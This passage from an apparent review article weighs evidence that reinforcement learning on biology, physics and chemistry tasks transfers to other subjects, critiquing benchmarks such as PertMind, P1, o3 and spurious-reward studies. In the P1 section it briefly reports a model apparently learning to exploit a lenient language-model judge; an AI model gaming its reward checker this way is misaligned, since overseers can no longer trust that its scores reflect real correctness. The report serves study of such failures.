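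If all eight sampled answers to a question give the same label, the model can still learn from any differences in their pathway and format rewards. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even small differences can change the model as much as the difference between a right and a wrong label. This may be why a version trained with shuffled pathway labels did worse than the model did before GRPO.

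Before GRPO, the researchers gave the model one pass of SFT on its own answers that had the right label and supported their claims with evidence from the prompt. This was the first stage to improve prediction substantially. GRPO with only the gene reward led to a modest further improvement, and adding the pathway reward produced the best scores.

### New cells, familiar drugs

Wu and colleagues kept all data from five cell lines (C32, HepG2C3A, HOP62, Hs 766T and PANC-1) out of training, so the model could not learn how a cell line responded to a drug from most of its genes and then be tested on the remaining genes in the same experiment. A random split of the questions would have allowed this. Holding out whole cell lines also matches the rules of VCWorld, an existing benchmark on which PertMind equalled or slightly beat a system built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger Google model.

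However, the drugs and genes in the test also appear in training. The prompt may include the measured result for the same drug and gene in another cell line, and copying that result could often be a good guess. The starting model also saw retrieved cases, so retrieval alone can't explain PertMind's improvement. But PertMind may have improved partly by learning to rely on those cases, and a baseline that copied the result of the closest case would show how accurate copying is.

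### Transfer to other biological tasks

Wu and colleagues also tried PertMind on four kinds of task that were absent from its training. They plot the scores in charts and describe the results mostly in words:

| Task | Size of test | Result | Compared with the model before GRPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the altered gene from the cells' response | 69 candidate genes | Close to CellNavi, a model trained for this task | Yes, and PertMind did much better |
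| Identify two genes altered together | 131 pairs, 105 candidate genes | Better than CellNavi on the harder gene of each pair, worse on the easier one | No |
| Rank the genes likely to matter in a screening experiment | 334 screens | PertMind's notes improved the rankings of three larger models | No |
| Name the process that a set of genes shares | 1,106 gene sets | PertMind's notes brought other systems' answers closer to the reference names | No |

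The first task reverses the training question. PertMind received data on which genes had become more or less active in human T cells and had to identify the cause. The possible causes were genes that researchers had turned up or down with CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, rather than drugs. A random ranking would put the right gene first 1.4% of the time and in the top five 7.2% of the time.

PertMind's lead over the SFT model on this task is the study's best evidence that GRPO produced transfer. But PertMind could be ahead partly because it gives a usable ranking more often. This is a particular concern in the comparison with the starting model, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

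The result on pairs of genes is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues suggest that PertMind may have drawn on a language model's general ability to combine ideas. If so, Qwen3-4B-Base might have done just as well without any training in biology.

In the screening and naming tasks, PertMind wrote background notes and another system gave the answer. On 36 of the screens, the researchers replaced these notes with generic advice, text that only supplied a format, or PertMind's notes on a different screen. None of these helped as much as the matching notes, so the content of the notes mattered. The researchers did not test notes from the untrained Qwen model, which might also have contained useful information about each experiment.

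Of the 1,106 gene sets in the naming task, 1,000 come from Gene Ontology, a database that also supplied facts for PertMind's training prompts, so PertMind may have learned the wording of the reference answers.

### What "emergent" means for PertMind

Wu and colleagues call an ability emergent if it appears on a task they did not train the model on. By this definition, something Qwen3-4B-Base could already do would qualify, although many readers will take "emergent" to mean new to the model. "Transfer" better describes the result on identifying a single altered gene. The comparisons on the other three tasks do not establish transfer. According to the *PertMind* page on Hugging Face, success on untrained tasks doesn't prove that the model's written reasoning describes the real biological mechanism.

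The researchers also argue that reinforcement learning made PertMind choose more reliably among strategies it already had. Their evidence is that when they sampled up to 50 answers to each drug question from the starting model, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose sharply over the first few answers.

This is very weak evidence because, as in the crystal study, random guessing could produce much the same result. Each question has only three possible answers, so eight random guesses would include the right one 96% of the time. Taking the most common answer was hardly better than taking a single one, which suggests that the model's mistakes were consistent and not just random.

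The same check would be more informative on the task of identifying one altered gene among 69, because eight different random guesses would include the right gene only about 12% of the time. If the starting model did much better than that, it probably had some of the ability before training.

### PertMind's scores outside biology

Wu and colleagues tested general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and CMMLU, a similar Chinese test covering 67. They ran each test with no worked examples and with five. PertMind's overall accuracy was close to that of the starting model and the SFT model, but consistently a little lower.

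Training on cell experiments therefore did little damage to the knowledge these tests measure, and there is no sign that it improved performance in other subjects. Multiple-choice tests miss some kinds of forgetting, however, and would also miss many possible gains, since answering them doesn't involve writing a program or a long proof.

The researchers suggest that PertMind kept its general abilities partly because a KL penalty held it close to the SFT model during GRPO. This is plausible, but they did not test it, since every GRPO version they compared used the same penalty. The training also adjusted only a set of added weights, as in the crystal study.

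### DNA, RNA and protein tasks

PertMind's results come from one sequence of training stages. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models to find out what each stage contributes. They used two small Qwen3 models and a small Gemma model, connected to networks already trained on DNA, gene activity or proteins. These networks turn biological data into numbers the language model can take as input.

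For each task, the researchers reserved a set of unfamiliar cases:

| Data | Task | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | Work out how a genetic variant leads to a disease | Pathway networks absent from training |
| RNA | Choose the best drug target from five genes | Hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer |
| Proteins | Predict what a protein does | Two species absent from training |

In these cases, which Fesser and colleagues call out-of-domain, the task stays the same and only the biological material changes. That is a much smaller change than going from chemistry to code, or even from PertMind's training question to its reverse. The study's main experiments include no test outside biology.

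The first stage, continued pretraining on biological text, improved performance after almost every later stage, especially on unfamiliar cases. Fesser and colleagues say the benefit was larger after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But for the smaller Qwen model on unfamiliar DNA cases, they report a benefit of about 20 percentage points after SFT and 8 after reinforcement learning.

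SFT improved performance on familiar cases for much longer than on unfamiliar ones. On the DNA task, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on familiar pathways rose from about 68% after one pass through the data to 90% after 16. On unfamiliar pathways, it peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and fell back to 68% by the 32nd. In the RNA experiments, accuracy on the unfamiliar disease fell by roughly 18 points from its peak.

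Adding new examples was safer than repeating old ones. The researchers scored the protein task with F_max, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly predicted functions. With a single pass of SFT, increasing the data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples raised the smaller Qwen model's score on unfamiliar species from 0.11 to 0.22.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO, starting from a strong SFT model, generally improved performance on both familiar and unfamiliar cases:

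| Model and task | Reported gain on unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|
| Qwen models, DNA | About 5 percentage points |
| Gemma, RNA | 15 percentage points |
| Larger Qwen model, proteins | About 0.08 on F_max |

Most of these gains came in the first few passes. The researchers measured them from the model after one pass of reinforcement learning, so the figures don't measure transfer from the SFT model it started as. On the RNA task, the smaller Qwen model got worse when reinforcement learning began, so part of its later gain made up for that drop.

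A comparison of complete training schedules gives clearer evidence. Each model received eight passes through the data, split differently between SFT and reinforcement learning. One to three passes of SFT followed by reinforcement learning generally worked best on unfamiliar cases, reaching about 78% accuracy on DNA. SFT alone reached about 71% with the smaller Qwen model and 68% with Gemma. Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than the mixture.

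This is good evidence for stopping SFT early and then using reinforcement learning, at least on these tasks. It is less clear how much the reinforcement learning added, because eight passes of SFT may already have damaged performance on unfamiliar cases. A pass of reinforcement learning also takes more computing power than a pass of SFT.

### Why biology might transfer less readily than mathematics

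Fesser and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar problem in mathematics or code often has the same structure as the training problems, even if the details look different. The rules of algebra, for example, apply to a new equation. But an unfamiliar pathway, disease or species may work by a different mechanism, so knowing how one pathway causes a disease may reveal little about another.

PertMind's success at identifying an altered gene is consistent with this argument. The task reversed the question used in training but still depended on how genes and pathways affect one another, so much of what the model had learned remained useful.

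However, Fesser and colleagues did not run the same experiments on mathematics or code, so their comparison between fields is a hypothesis. The decline during SFT isn't enough to support it, because SFT on mathematics also made models worse at other tasks. The unfamiliar cases also weren't always harder. After one pass of SFT on 20,000 proteins, the larger Qwen model scored just above 0.30 on the two unfamiliar species and about 0.27 on familiar ones.

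### Questions drawn from research papers

Experimental records cover only a small part of biology. Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026), in *BioAlchemy*, used language models to turn 77,700 research articles into 345,000 questions, most of them multiple-choice. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on about 150,000 of the questions. All five of their tests were biological or biomedical, and the scores are percentages:

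| Test | Qwen3-8B | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 42.7 | 46.2 |
| SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences) | 8.4 | 22.3 |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 5.8 | 15.2 |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 69.0 | 68.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, biology questions | 42.6 | 62.1 |
| Average | 33.7 | 42.8 |

The average gain of 9.1 points is less certain than it looks because over 40% of it comes from GPQA-Diamond, which has only 19 biology questions. The 19.5-point rise on that benchmark amounts to fewer than four extra correct answers. Hsu and colleagues repeated each test ten times, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but doesn't make up for having so few questions.

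Most of the remaining gain comes from SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios, where Qwen3-8B started at 8.4% and 5.8%. Both tests are multiple-choice, and random guessing would normally score higher. The model may often have declined to answer, run out of tokens or given an answer that the scoring program could not read. The training gave small rewards for correct formatting, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with biology.

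Scores changed much less on the two tests with believable starting scores and a reasonable number of questions, rising 3.5 points on ProtocolQA and falling 0.7 on PubMedQA. Training on questions from the literature may have helped the model reason about laboratory procedures, but it did not improve its reading of research abstracts.

Hsu and colleagues also compared RLVR and SFT, using 50,000 of their questions for each. RLVR averaged 40.4, and SFT on answers from a larger Llama model averaged 36.2. Much of the difference again comes from GPQA-Diamond, where RLVR scored 57.9 and SFT scored 44.2, a gap of between two and three questions.

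### Training on several biological tasks together

A wider mixture of tasks might encourage a model to learn methods that work across biology. OwkinZero, which Wu and colleagues cite as an earlier use of RLVR in the field, is a family of models trained on more than 300,000 questions about drug discovery. The questions cover gene activity, drug responses, protein structure and whether a protein would make a good drug target. Where possible, the developers used private data or data released after the original models' pretraining, to reduce the chance that the models had already seen the answers.

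OwkinZero's developers report that models trained on a mixture of these tasks outperform specialists trained on one. This comparison is also confined to biology. It is evidence of transfer only on tasks that neither kind of model was trained on, since a mixed model has an advantage on any test that resembles part of its own training. A fair comparison would also train both on the same number of questions, because a mixed model trained on 160,000 questions has had more training than a specialist trained on 20,000, as well as more variety.

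## Physics and olympiad problems, from open models to the large laboratories

Physics is closer to mathematics than chemistry or biology is, because most of its exam problems end in a calculation. Open models trained only on physics have improved at mathematics and olympiad chemistry, but their programming has barely changed. Systems from large laboratories such as OpenAI do well in many subjects, but outsiders can't tell how much of that is transfer without knowing which subjects the training covered.

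### From a simulated scene to a checked answer

Physics has fewer ready-made questions with checkable answers than mathematics does. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates such questions with MuJoCo, a simulator that calculates how objects move under forces. The program picks objects such as blocks, pulleys and ramps, and connects them in ways that make physical sense. It then runs the simulation and records quantities such as speed, acceleration and the tension in each string. Finally, it uses templates to describe the scene in text and ask about one of the recorded quantities.

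Suppose a string over a fixed pulley connects a 3 kg block to a 2 kg block. The heavier block accelerates downwards at g × (3 − 2)/(3 + 2), or 1.96 metres per second squared, so after two seconds it is moving at 3.92 metres per second. The program can generate three types of question about this scene. A numeric question asks for the speed after two seconds, a reverse question gives the speed and asks for one of the masses, and a symbolic question asks for a formula. A numeric answer earns the reward if it is within 5% of the simulator's value, here between about 3.73 and 4.12.

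Some simulated questions would teach bad habits because a model could get the right answer through faulty reasoning. For example, it might treat a block and the movable wedge it slides on as a single heavy object. To catch these cases, the program removes parts of the scene or joins them together, then reruns the simulation. It discards the question if the answer stays the same, which happens for about 15% of questions. The program also cuts off a recording when an object's acceleration suddenly jumps, as when a block hits a pulley, because the question doesn't describe the collision.

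The researchers trained five Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Four runs used about 6,400 numeric questions each, and the fifth, on Qwen3-30B, was half as long to save computing power.

The algorithm was GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one for each token. To get that ratio, it divides each token's new probability by its old one and takes the geometric mean of the results. For a three-token answer with ratios of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, this is the cube root of 1.08, or about 1.03.

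### Gains on real physics problems

The main test was 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), a competition for school students. A second test used 512 problems from an Indian textbook. The scores are percentages:

| Starting model | IPhO before | IPhO after | Textbook before | Textbook after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 | 15.1 | 44.5 | 46.3 |
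| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1 | 20.5 | 49.3 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8 | 25.2 | 50.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 53.9 | 59.0 |

Prabhudesai and colleagues claim gains of 5 to 10 points on the olympiad problems, but the scores rose by about 4 to 8 points, or three to six questions. All five models improved on both tests, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

The 32B model also gained 3 to 4 points on two other physics tests and 17.9 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian entrance exam. The researchers attribute the larger gain to JEEBench's similarity to the simulated scenes. Because it is so much larger than the others, part of it might also come from a change in how the model presents its answers.

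The main results include two tests outside physics, both in mathematics. The 32B model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 10.8 to 12.5, only four more correct answers in 240 attempts. Its score on MATH500 rose from 78.4 to 82.8, or 22 more problems out of 500. The MATH500 gain is better evidence of transfer, although the model may simply have learned to produce longer answers. In the Qwen3-30B run, answers became longer as accuracy rose.

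SFT on 200,000 simulated questions, with solutions from stronger OpenAI models, lowered the 32B model's olympiad score from 19.8 to 15.9. As in the experiments with mathematics, SFT did more harm than reinforcement, although the drop amounts to only three questions.

### Mathematics training helps with physics too

To find out whether the simulated physics mattered, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the 3B model on different data and tested each version on the olympiad problems:

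| Reinforcement training | IPhO score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7 |
| Simulator, reverse questions | 5.8 |
| Simulator, numeric questions with shortcuts left in | 7.1 |
| Simulator, symbolic questions | 7.5 |
| Mathematics only | 10.0 |
| Mathematics and simulator | 10.4 |
| Simulator, filtered numeric questions | 13.2 |

Training on mathematics alone produced more than half the gain of the best simulator run and beat three of the four simulator runs. The advantage specific to simulated physics is 3.2 points, or two to three questions. It is unclear how much data the best run used, because the researchers say it was trained on a subset of about 1,000 questions but report an identical score for the full run of about 6,400.

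At 32 billion parameters, simulator training shows no visible advantage over mathematics training. Two versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained on mathematics scored 24.7 and 25.5 on the olympiad problems, and the simulator-trained version scored 25.2. The researchers instead compare the mathematics models with their simulator-trained Qwen3-30B, which scored 40.0, but Qwen3-30B already scored 35.6 before that training.

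These comparisons cover only physics tests. Testing the same models on mathematics would show how close training on simulated physics comes to matching training on mathematics itself. In the Guru experiments, models trained on science questions did almost as well on mathematics tests as models trained on mathematics.

### P1: physics training for stronger models

The models in the simulator study were fairly weak at olympiad physics. In *P1*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained two much stronger models, the "Thinking" versions of Qwen3 with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Both could already reason at length before this training, which used only reinforcement learning, with no SFT, and only physics problems.

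They collected 5,065 problems, about four fifths from olympiads held up to 2023 and the rest from competition textbooks. They then removed those that the smaller starting model never solved or solved more than 70% of the time. Many problems require several results, and the reward is the share the model gets right, so three correct out of four earn 0.75.

A program checked the answers using algebra software, which can recognise that 2(a + b) and 2a + 2b are equal. The program still rejected some correct answers, so the researchers tried adding a language model as a second judge. The trained model's answers then became much longer and its olympiad scores fell. The researchers suspect that the judge approved some wrong answers and that the trained model learned to exploit this, so they used only the program for the final training.

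P1-235B scored 21.2 out of 30 on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, above the gold-medal line of 19.7. Chen and colleagues report that no open model had reached gold before. The model it was trained from scored 17.1, enough for silver.

Across 13 recent competitions, the average score rose from 33.5 to 35.9 for the larger model and from 29.9 to 32.5 for the smaller one, out of a possible 52.9. The larger starting model had already reached the gold standard in 10 of the 13, and P1 reached it in 12, so most of P1's ability in physics came from the starting model.

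The researchers also tested both models on other subjects before and after training:

| Test | 30B model | 235B model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 90.4 → 91.0 | 94.6 → 95.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 85.0 → 91.0 | 94.2 → 95.0 |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 71.3 → 76.9 | 81.7 → 80.8 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics) | 58.7 → 66.2 | 66.0 → 70.8 |
| AMOBench (mathematics) | 34.5 → 44.3 | 50.0 → 53.5 |
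| BeyondAIME (mathematics) | 63.8 → 69.8 | 73.8 → 73.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 73.0 → 74.4 | 79.4 → 81.4 |
| HLE (expert questions in many subjects) | 11.6 → 14.3 | 17.5 → 19.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 66.7 → 68.1 | 76.2 → 75.8 |
| LiveBench (general reasoning) | 76.6 → 77.0 | 80.3 → 79.8 |

The smaller model gained an average of 5.9 points on the six mathematics tests, and the larger one gained 1.4. Both starting models already did well on most of these tests, so the gains are unlikely to come from fixing unreadable answers. The smaller model's gains are some of the better evidence that training on a science can improve performance in another subject.

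The gains outside mathematics were much smaller. GPQA and HLE both include physics questions, so even the gains there may come partly from training on physics. The smaller model gained 1.4 points on coding and 0.4 on general reasoning, while the larger one lost 0.4 and 0.5. As in Guru's science run, scores rose far more in mathematics than in coding.

### What the P1 comparison isolates

P1's before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of the training run unusually well because the starting models are public, no supervised fine-tuning came between them and the run, and the run covered only physics. But the comparison doesn't show that the gains came from training on physics in particular.

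During training, the researchers raised the limit on answer length from about 48,000 tokens to 64,000 for the smaller model and 80,000 for the larger, and the average answer grew longer. Practice at working longer on hard problems could improve performance in olympiad mathematics, whatever the subject of the problems. The researchers report no comparison with training on another subject that could rule this out.

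Chen and colleagues suggest that physics problems share features with mathematics and code, such as manipulating symbols and reasoning in many steps. This explanation fits the mathematics results better than the coding ones. If those shared features were enough for reasoning to carry over, coding should have improved by more than a point or so, since both models had plenty of room to improve on LiveCodeBench.

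The clearest result is that P1 lost little general ability. The larger model, which the *P1* page on Hugging Face describes as specialized in physics reasoning, scores within half a point of its general-purpose starting model on coding. ether0 lost far more, perhaps largely because its training included supervised fine-tuning and P1's did not. But P1's tests mostly require a single correct answer, so they could miss damage to conversation or writing.

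### Chemistry improved as much as physics

Many olympiad problems depend on a diagram, which P1 cannot take as input. In *P1-VL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models that accept images, again using reinforcement learning on physics alone. The 8,033 training problems include the olympiad problems used for P1 and more textbook questions, and about two thirds have images. The average score on the 13 physics competitions rose from 29.7 to 35.0 for the smaller model and from 33.9 to 39.3 for the larger.

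The researchers also ran P1, P1-VL and their starting models on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a text-only test with 10 questions in biology, 40 in chemistry and 50 in physics. These results separate the sciences, which the P1 paper's own tests do not:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1-30B | 10.0 → 15.0 | 47.8 → 61.9 | 45.3 → 56.3 |
| P1-235B | 26.3 → 22.5 | 58.1 → 67.2 | 57.3 → 65.8 |
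| P1-VL-30B | 18.8 → 20.0 | 49.4 → 58.8 | 43.5 → 54.0 |
| P1-VL-235B | 26.3 → 30.0 | 61.9 → 71.3 | 57.8 → 65.5 |

Chemistry scores rose by an average of 10.5 points and physics scores by 9.4. The models had trained on thousands of physics problems, so if the gains came mainly from learning physics, physics scores should have risen more. The similar gains suggest that the models learned skills useful for olympiad problems in both subjects, such as setting up and checking long calculations. Some of the knowledge also overlaps, since olympiad chemistry often involves energy, gases and rates of change.

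A gain of 10.5 points on 40 questions is only about four more correct answers, and the four models aren't independent experiments because they share much of their training data. Still, all four improved by at least nine points, which is hard to dismiss as chance. The biology results are too noisy to interpret, because each change equals half a question or less.

Olympiad chemistry is also very different from ether0's tasks. A model that can calculate the energy released by a reaction may be no better at designing a molecule or predicting the product of an unfamiliar reaction. The result is evidence of transfer between two kinds of exam, but claims about laboratory chemistry would need other tests.

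P1-VL also improved at mathematics. On AMOBench, the larger model gained 8.5 points and the smaller one 7.5, so a bigger model doesn't always benefit less. The larger text-only P1 had gained only 3.5 points on that test.

On EMMA-Mini, a test of reasoning with images, the two models gained 1.7 and 3.4 points. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the models became better at combining information from several images. They froze the parts of the network that process images before the language model receives them, so any improvement must come from how the language model uses the visual information.

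Like the P1 study, the P1-VL study has no comparable training run on another subject. But it shows that an advantage after training can come from the starting model. P1-VL-235B beat P1-235B by 2.3 points overall on FrontierScience-Olympiad, but its starting model was already 1.8 points ahead, so training on images explains little of the lead.

### A physics model retrained for mathematical proofs

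In May 2026, another group that included several of P1's developers built a proof-writing model, SU-01, from P1-30B (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026, *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*). They chose P1-30B because it was already strong in both mathematics and physics. SU-01 scored 35 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the gold-medal threshold.

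SU-01 reached that score using a test-time procedure in which the model repeatedly checks its own proof and repairs the faults it finds. With one direct answer to each problem, it cleared only the bronze line. In physics, it passed the IPhO gold lines for 2024 and 2025 without that procedure.

SU-01's developers say its scientific reasoning generalizes beyond mathematics and physics. They report the best overall score among models of similar size on FrontierScience-Research, a test of research-style science problems. But before reinforcement learning, SU-01 also had supervised fine-tuning on about 338,000 worked answers covering mathematics, science, code and following instructions. The developers included the code and instructions to keep the model from becoming too narrow. A good score in another science could come from this fine-tuning, from P1's earlier training or from the original Qwen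 model.

SU-01's developers found that SFT on long solutions can initially worsen a model that already reasons well. About four passes through the data were usually enough to recover most of the lost ability. They tracked how often the model ran out of tokens as a warning sign, because a model that is still adapting tends to repeat itself without reaching an answer. This fits the evidence from mathematics that some forgetting during SFT is temporary.

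### o1-ioi and o3: a specialist against a general model

Large laboratories have also compared specialized and general reasoning models. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI described o1-ioi, a system it built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI continued the reinforcement learning of o1, its first large reasoning model, on difficult programming problems and wrote a procedure for choosing among the model's answers. The system generated thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted the most promising programs.

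OpenAI then tested an early version of o3, a later model trained with more computing power and without this hand-written procedure. These are the ratings on simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site:

| System | Rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not trained to reason at length | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
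| o1-ioi, model alone | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The extra programming training added 134 points to o1's rating, and the selection procedure added another 407. o3 was then rated 510 points higher than the system with both additions.

The models ranked in the same order on the IOI problems. o1-ioi took part in 2024 under contest rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem, and scored 213 points out of 600. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal line of about 360. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 396 within the 50-submission limit. This version of o3 was newer than the one in the Codeforces test and had more recent training data.

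o3 had also learned to do some of what OpenAI had built by hand for o1-ioi. On problems where a solution was hard to check, it would write a second program that was slow but simple, then compare the two programs' outputs. OpenAI says this behaviour emerged from reinforcement learning.

The comparison is good evidence that a newer general model can overtake an older specialist, even one supported by a carefully designed procedure, but not that training on other subjects made o3 a better programmer. OpenAI calls o3 general in the sense that it doesn't rely on contest strategies written by people. Its training may have included a lot of programming, and it also had more computing power.

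The step from o1 to o1-ioi is closer to a test of transfer, because it adds training in one subject, programming, to a known model. Comparing the two models' scores in mathematics and science would have shown whether that training helped in other subjects or caused forgetting, but OpenAI compared them only on programming contests.

OpenAI also tested its models on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark in which models fix real bugs in existing programs. o1 scored 8.6 points higher than o1-preview, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. OpenAI concludes that better reasoning carries over from contests to practical work. That may be true, but these are successive general models, and each could have had more training in software engineering as well as in contest problems.

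### Why success in many subjects isn't proof of transfer

The same problem affects the large laboratories' results in mathematics and science. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry 2 and Gemini Deep Think have reached silver- or gold-medal standard on IMO problems, but a medal in one subject isn't evidence of transfer. A system with medals in several subjects might have learned reasoning that carries over between them, or it might have trained on each one. OpenAI's paper doesn't list the subjects o3 trained on or their proportions.

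For the Codeforces comparison, OpenAI used contests held after its training data ended and searched the data for matching problems. These checks make it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers, but they don't rule out training on thousands of similar contest problems.

Scores from late 2025 show how hard it is for outsiders to guess the cause. On the 13 physics competitions, P1-VL-235B averaged 39.3, against 40.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 42.7 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It trailed GPT-5.2 by much more in chemistry and biology on FrontierScience-Olympiad, scoring 71.3 against 89.0 in chemistry and 30.0 against 43.5 in biology.

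GPT-5.2's training is secret, so it might be further ahead in chemistry and biology because it trained on those subjects, retained more knowledge from pretraining, or has reasoning that transfers better. The physics-trained models are weaker but far more useful for studying transfer, because their developers published the starting model, the training subject, and the scores before and after training.

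## Whether the scientific content causes the gain

P1 improved at mathematics after training on physics problems, but equally long training on another subject might have helped as much. The main alternative explanations for the gain are a change in answer format, practice at writing longer answers, and reasoning ability the model already had from pretraining. If one of these is right, the choice of questions may hardly matter.

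Format probably accounts for much of the gain on ACPBench and CoQA after mathematics training. In Lyu, reinforcement raised the share of answers containing a marked box from 26.6% to 58.3%, counting only the multiple-choice answers outside mathematics that Lyu's program could read.

### What a comparison run changes

Suppose a model answers 50% of a 500-question programming test correctly, and 60% after reinforcement on chemistry. A second copy of the model, trained by reinforcement for equally long on everyday chat, reaches 59%. Training unrelated to chemistry raised the score by nine points, so the chemistry accounts for only one point of the first copy's 10-point gain.

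The one-point difference amounts to five questions, and each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference could easily be chance. If the chat copy had scored only 52%, chemistry training would account for eight points, and the case for transfer would be much stronger.

The chemistry model is better at programming in both cases, but the two cases support different predictions. If chat training gives nearly the same gain, we have little reason to expect more chemistry data to improve programming further.

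### Science questions against chat prompts

Chat has no answer key, so it needs a different kind of reward from chemistry, and comparing a chat run directly with a chemistry run would change both the questions and the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, using PPO with the same settings.

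The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions mostly on STEM subjects, or chat requests such as finding affordable accommodation in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The reward came from a verifier or a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that scores a whole response without a reference answer.

| Test | Starting model | Mathematics, verifier | STEM, verifier | STEM, reward model | Chat, reward model |
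|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7 | 41.3 | 42.4 | 41.3 | 43.6 |
| Minerva Math | 35.7 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 50.7 | 48.2 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 38.9 | 45.5 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 84.2 | 78.0 | 82.3 |
| MBPP (coding) | 44.1 | 61.1 | 62.2 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
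| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 35.1 | 47.8 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 65.9 | 73.7 | 79.4 |

Chat training nearly matched mathematics RLVR on most of the six mathematics and coding tests, but trailed on AIME and MBPP. STEM questions with a verifier raised the average score across the six tests by 11.9 points, and chat raised it by 10.9. This is close to the imaginary chemistry result. When both runs used the reward model, the STEM run gained 10.0 points, slightly less than chat.

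The only science test, GPQA-Diamond, is too noisy to show whether the scientific content causes the gain. The STEM model trained with a verifier scored 53.5 on it a third of the way through its run and 38.9 at the end. Training on more questions of the same kind didn't help much in math or coding. General-Reasoner-4B, trained on 46 times as many, scored 77.0 on MATH500 and 85.4 on HumanEval.

Yin and colleagues argue that the shared gain comes from better reasoning. Only 1.8% of the starting model's MATH500 answers were correct but badly formatted, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to around 20% after training. However, they count endless repetition and restating the problem as reasoning errors, so part of that drop could come from the model learning to finish its answers. On Arena-Hard, the starting model hit the token limit in 25.6% of its responses, compared with at most 3.2% for the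 trained models.

The coding gains look even more like a change of format. The model scored 7.3 on HumanEval after one pass through the mathematics problems and 81.1 after five. It can't have forgotten how to program and then relearned it from mathematics. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base started at 32.9 on HumanEval, well below the smaller model, then reached 84.8 after STEM training with a verifier and 90.2 after chat training.

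Longer answers explain little of the gain, since responses to MATH500 stayed close to their original length. There was some sign of a benefit beyond format, as the share of 90 AIME problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 33.3% to 36.7% after chat, 38.9% after mathematics and 42.2% after STEM training with a verifier. The STEM run solved five more problems than the chat run, which is at best a hint that STEM training added a benefit of its own.

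Conversational performance depended much more on the reward. With a verifier, AlpacaEval 2 scores never exceeded 35.1, whatever the prompts. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the same STEM questions added 12.7 points. The verifier runs still scored far above the base model, but probably because the model had learned the basic skill of answering a request. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct already had that skill, and verifier training raised its score only from 20.8 to about 23, while chat training with the reward model raised it to 35.1.

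Llama's mathematics and coding scores also changed little in most runs. The benefit of reinforcement on unrelated material therefore depends on the starting model, so a comparison on one model can't replace a comparison on another. Training on chat doesn't help by itself either, because SFT on 5,000 conversations lowered Qwen's MATH500 score to 46.2.

### Random and incorrect rewards

A stricter test keeps the questions but makes the reward uninformative. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, basing the reward on several substitutes for the correct answer. The model scored 49.4 on MATH-500 before this training.

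| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

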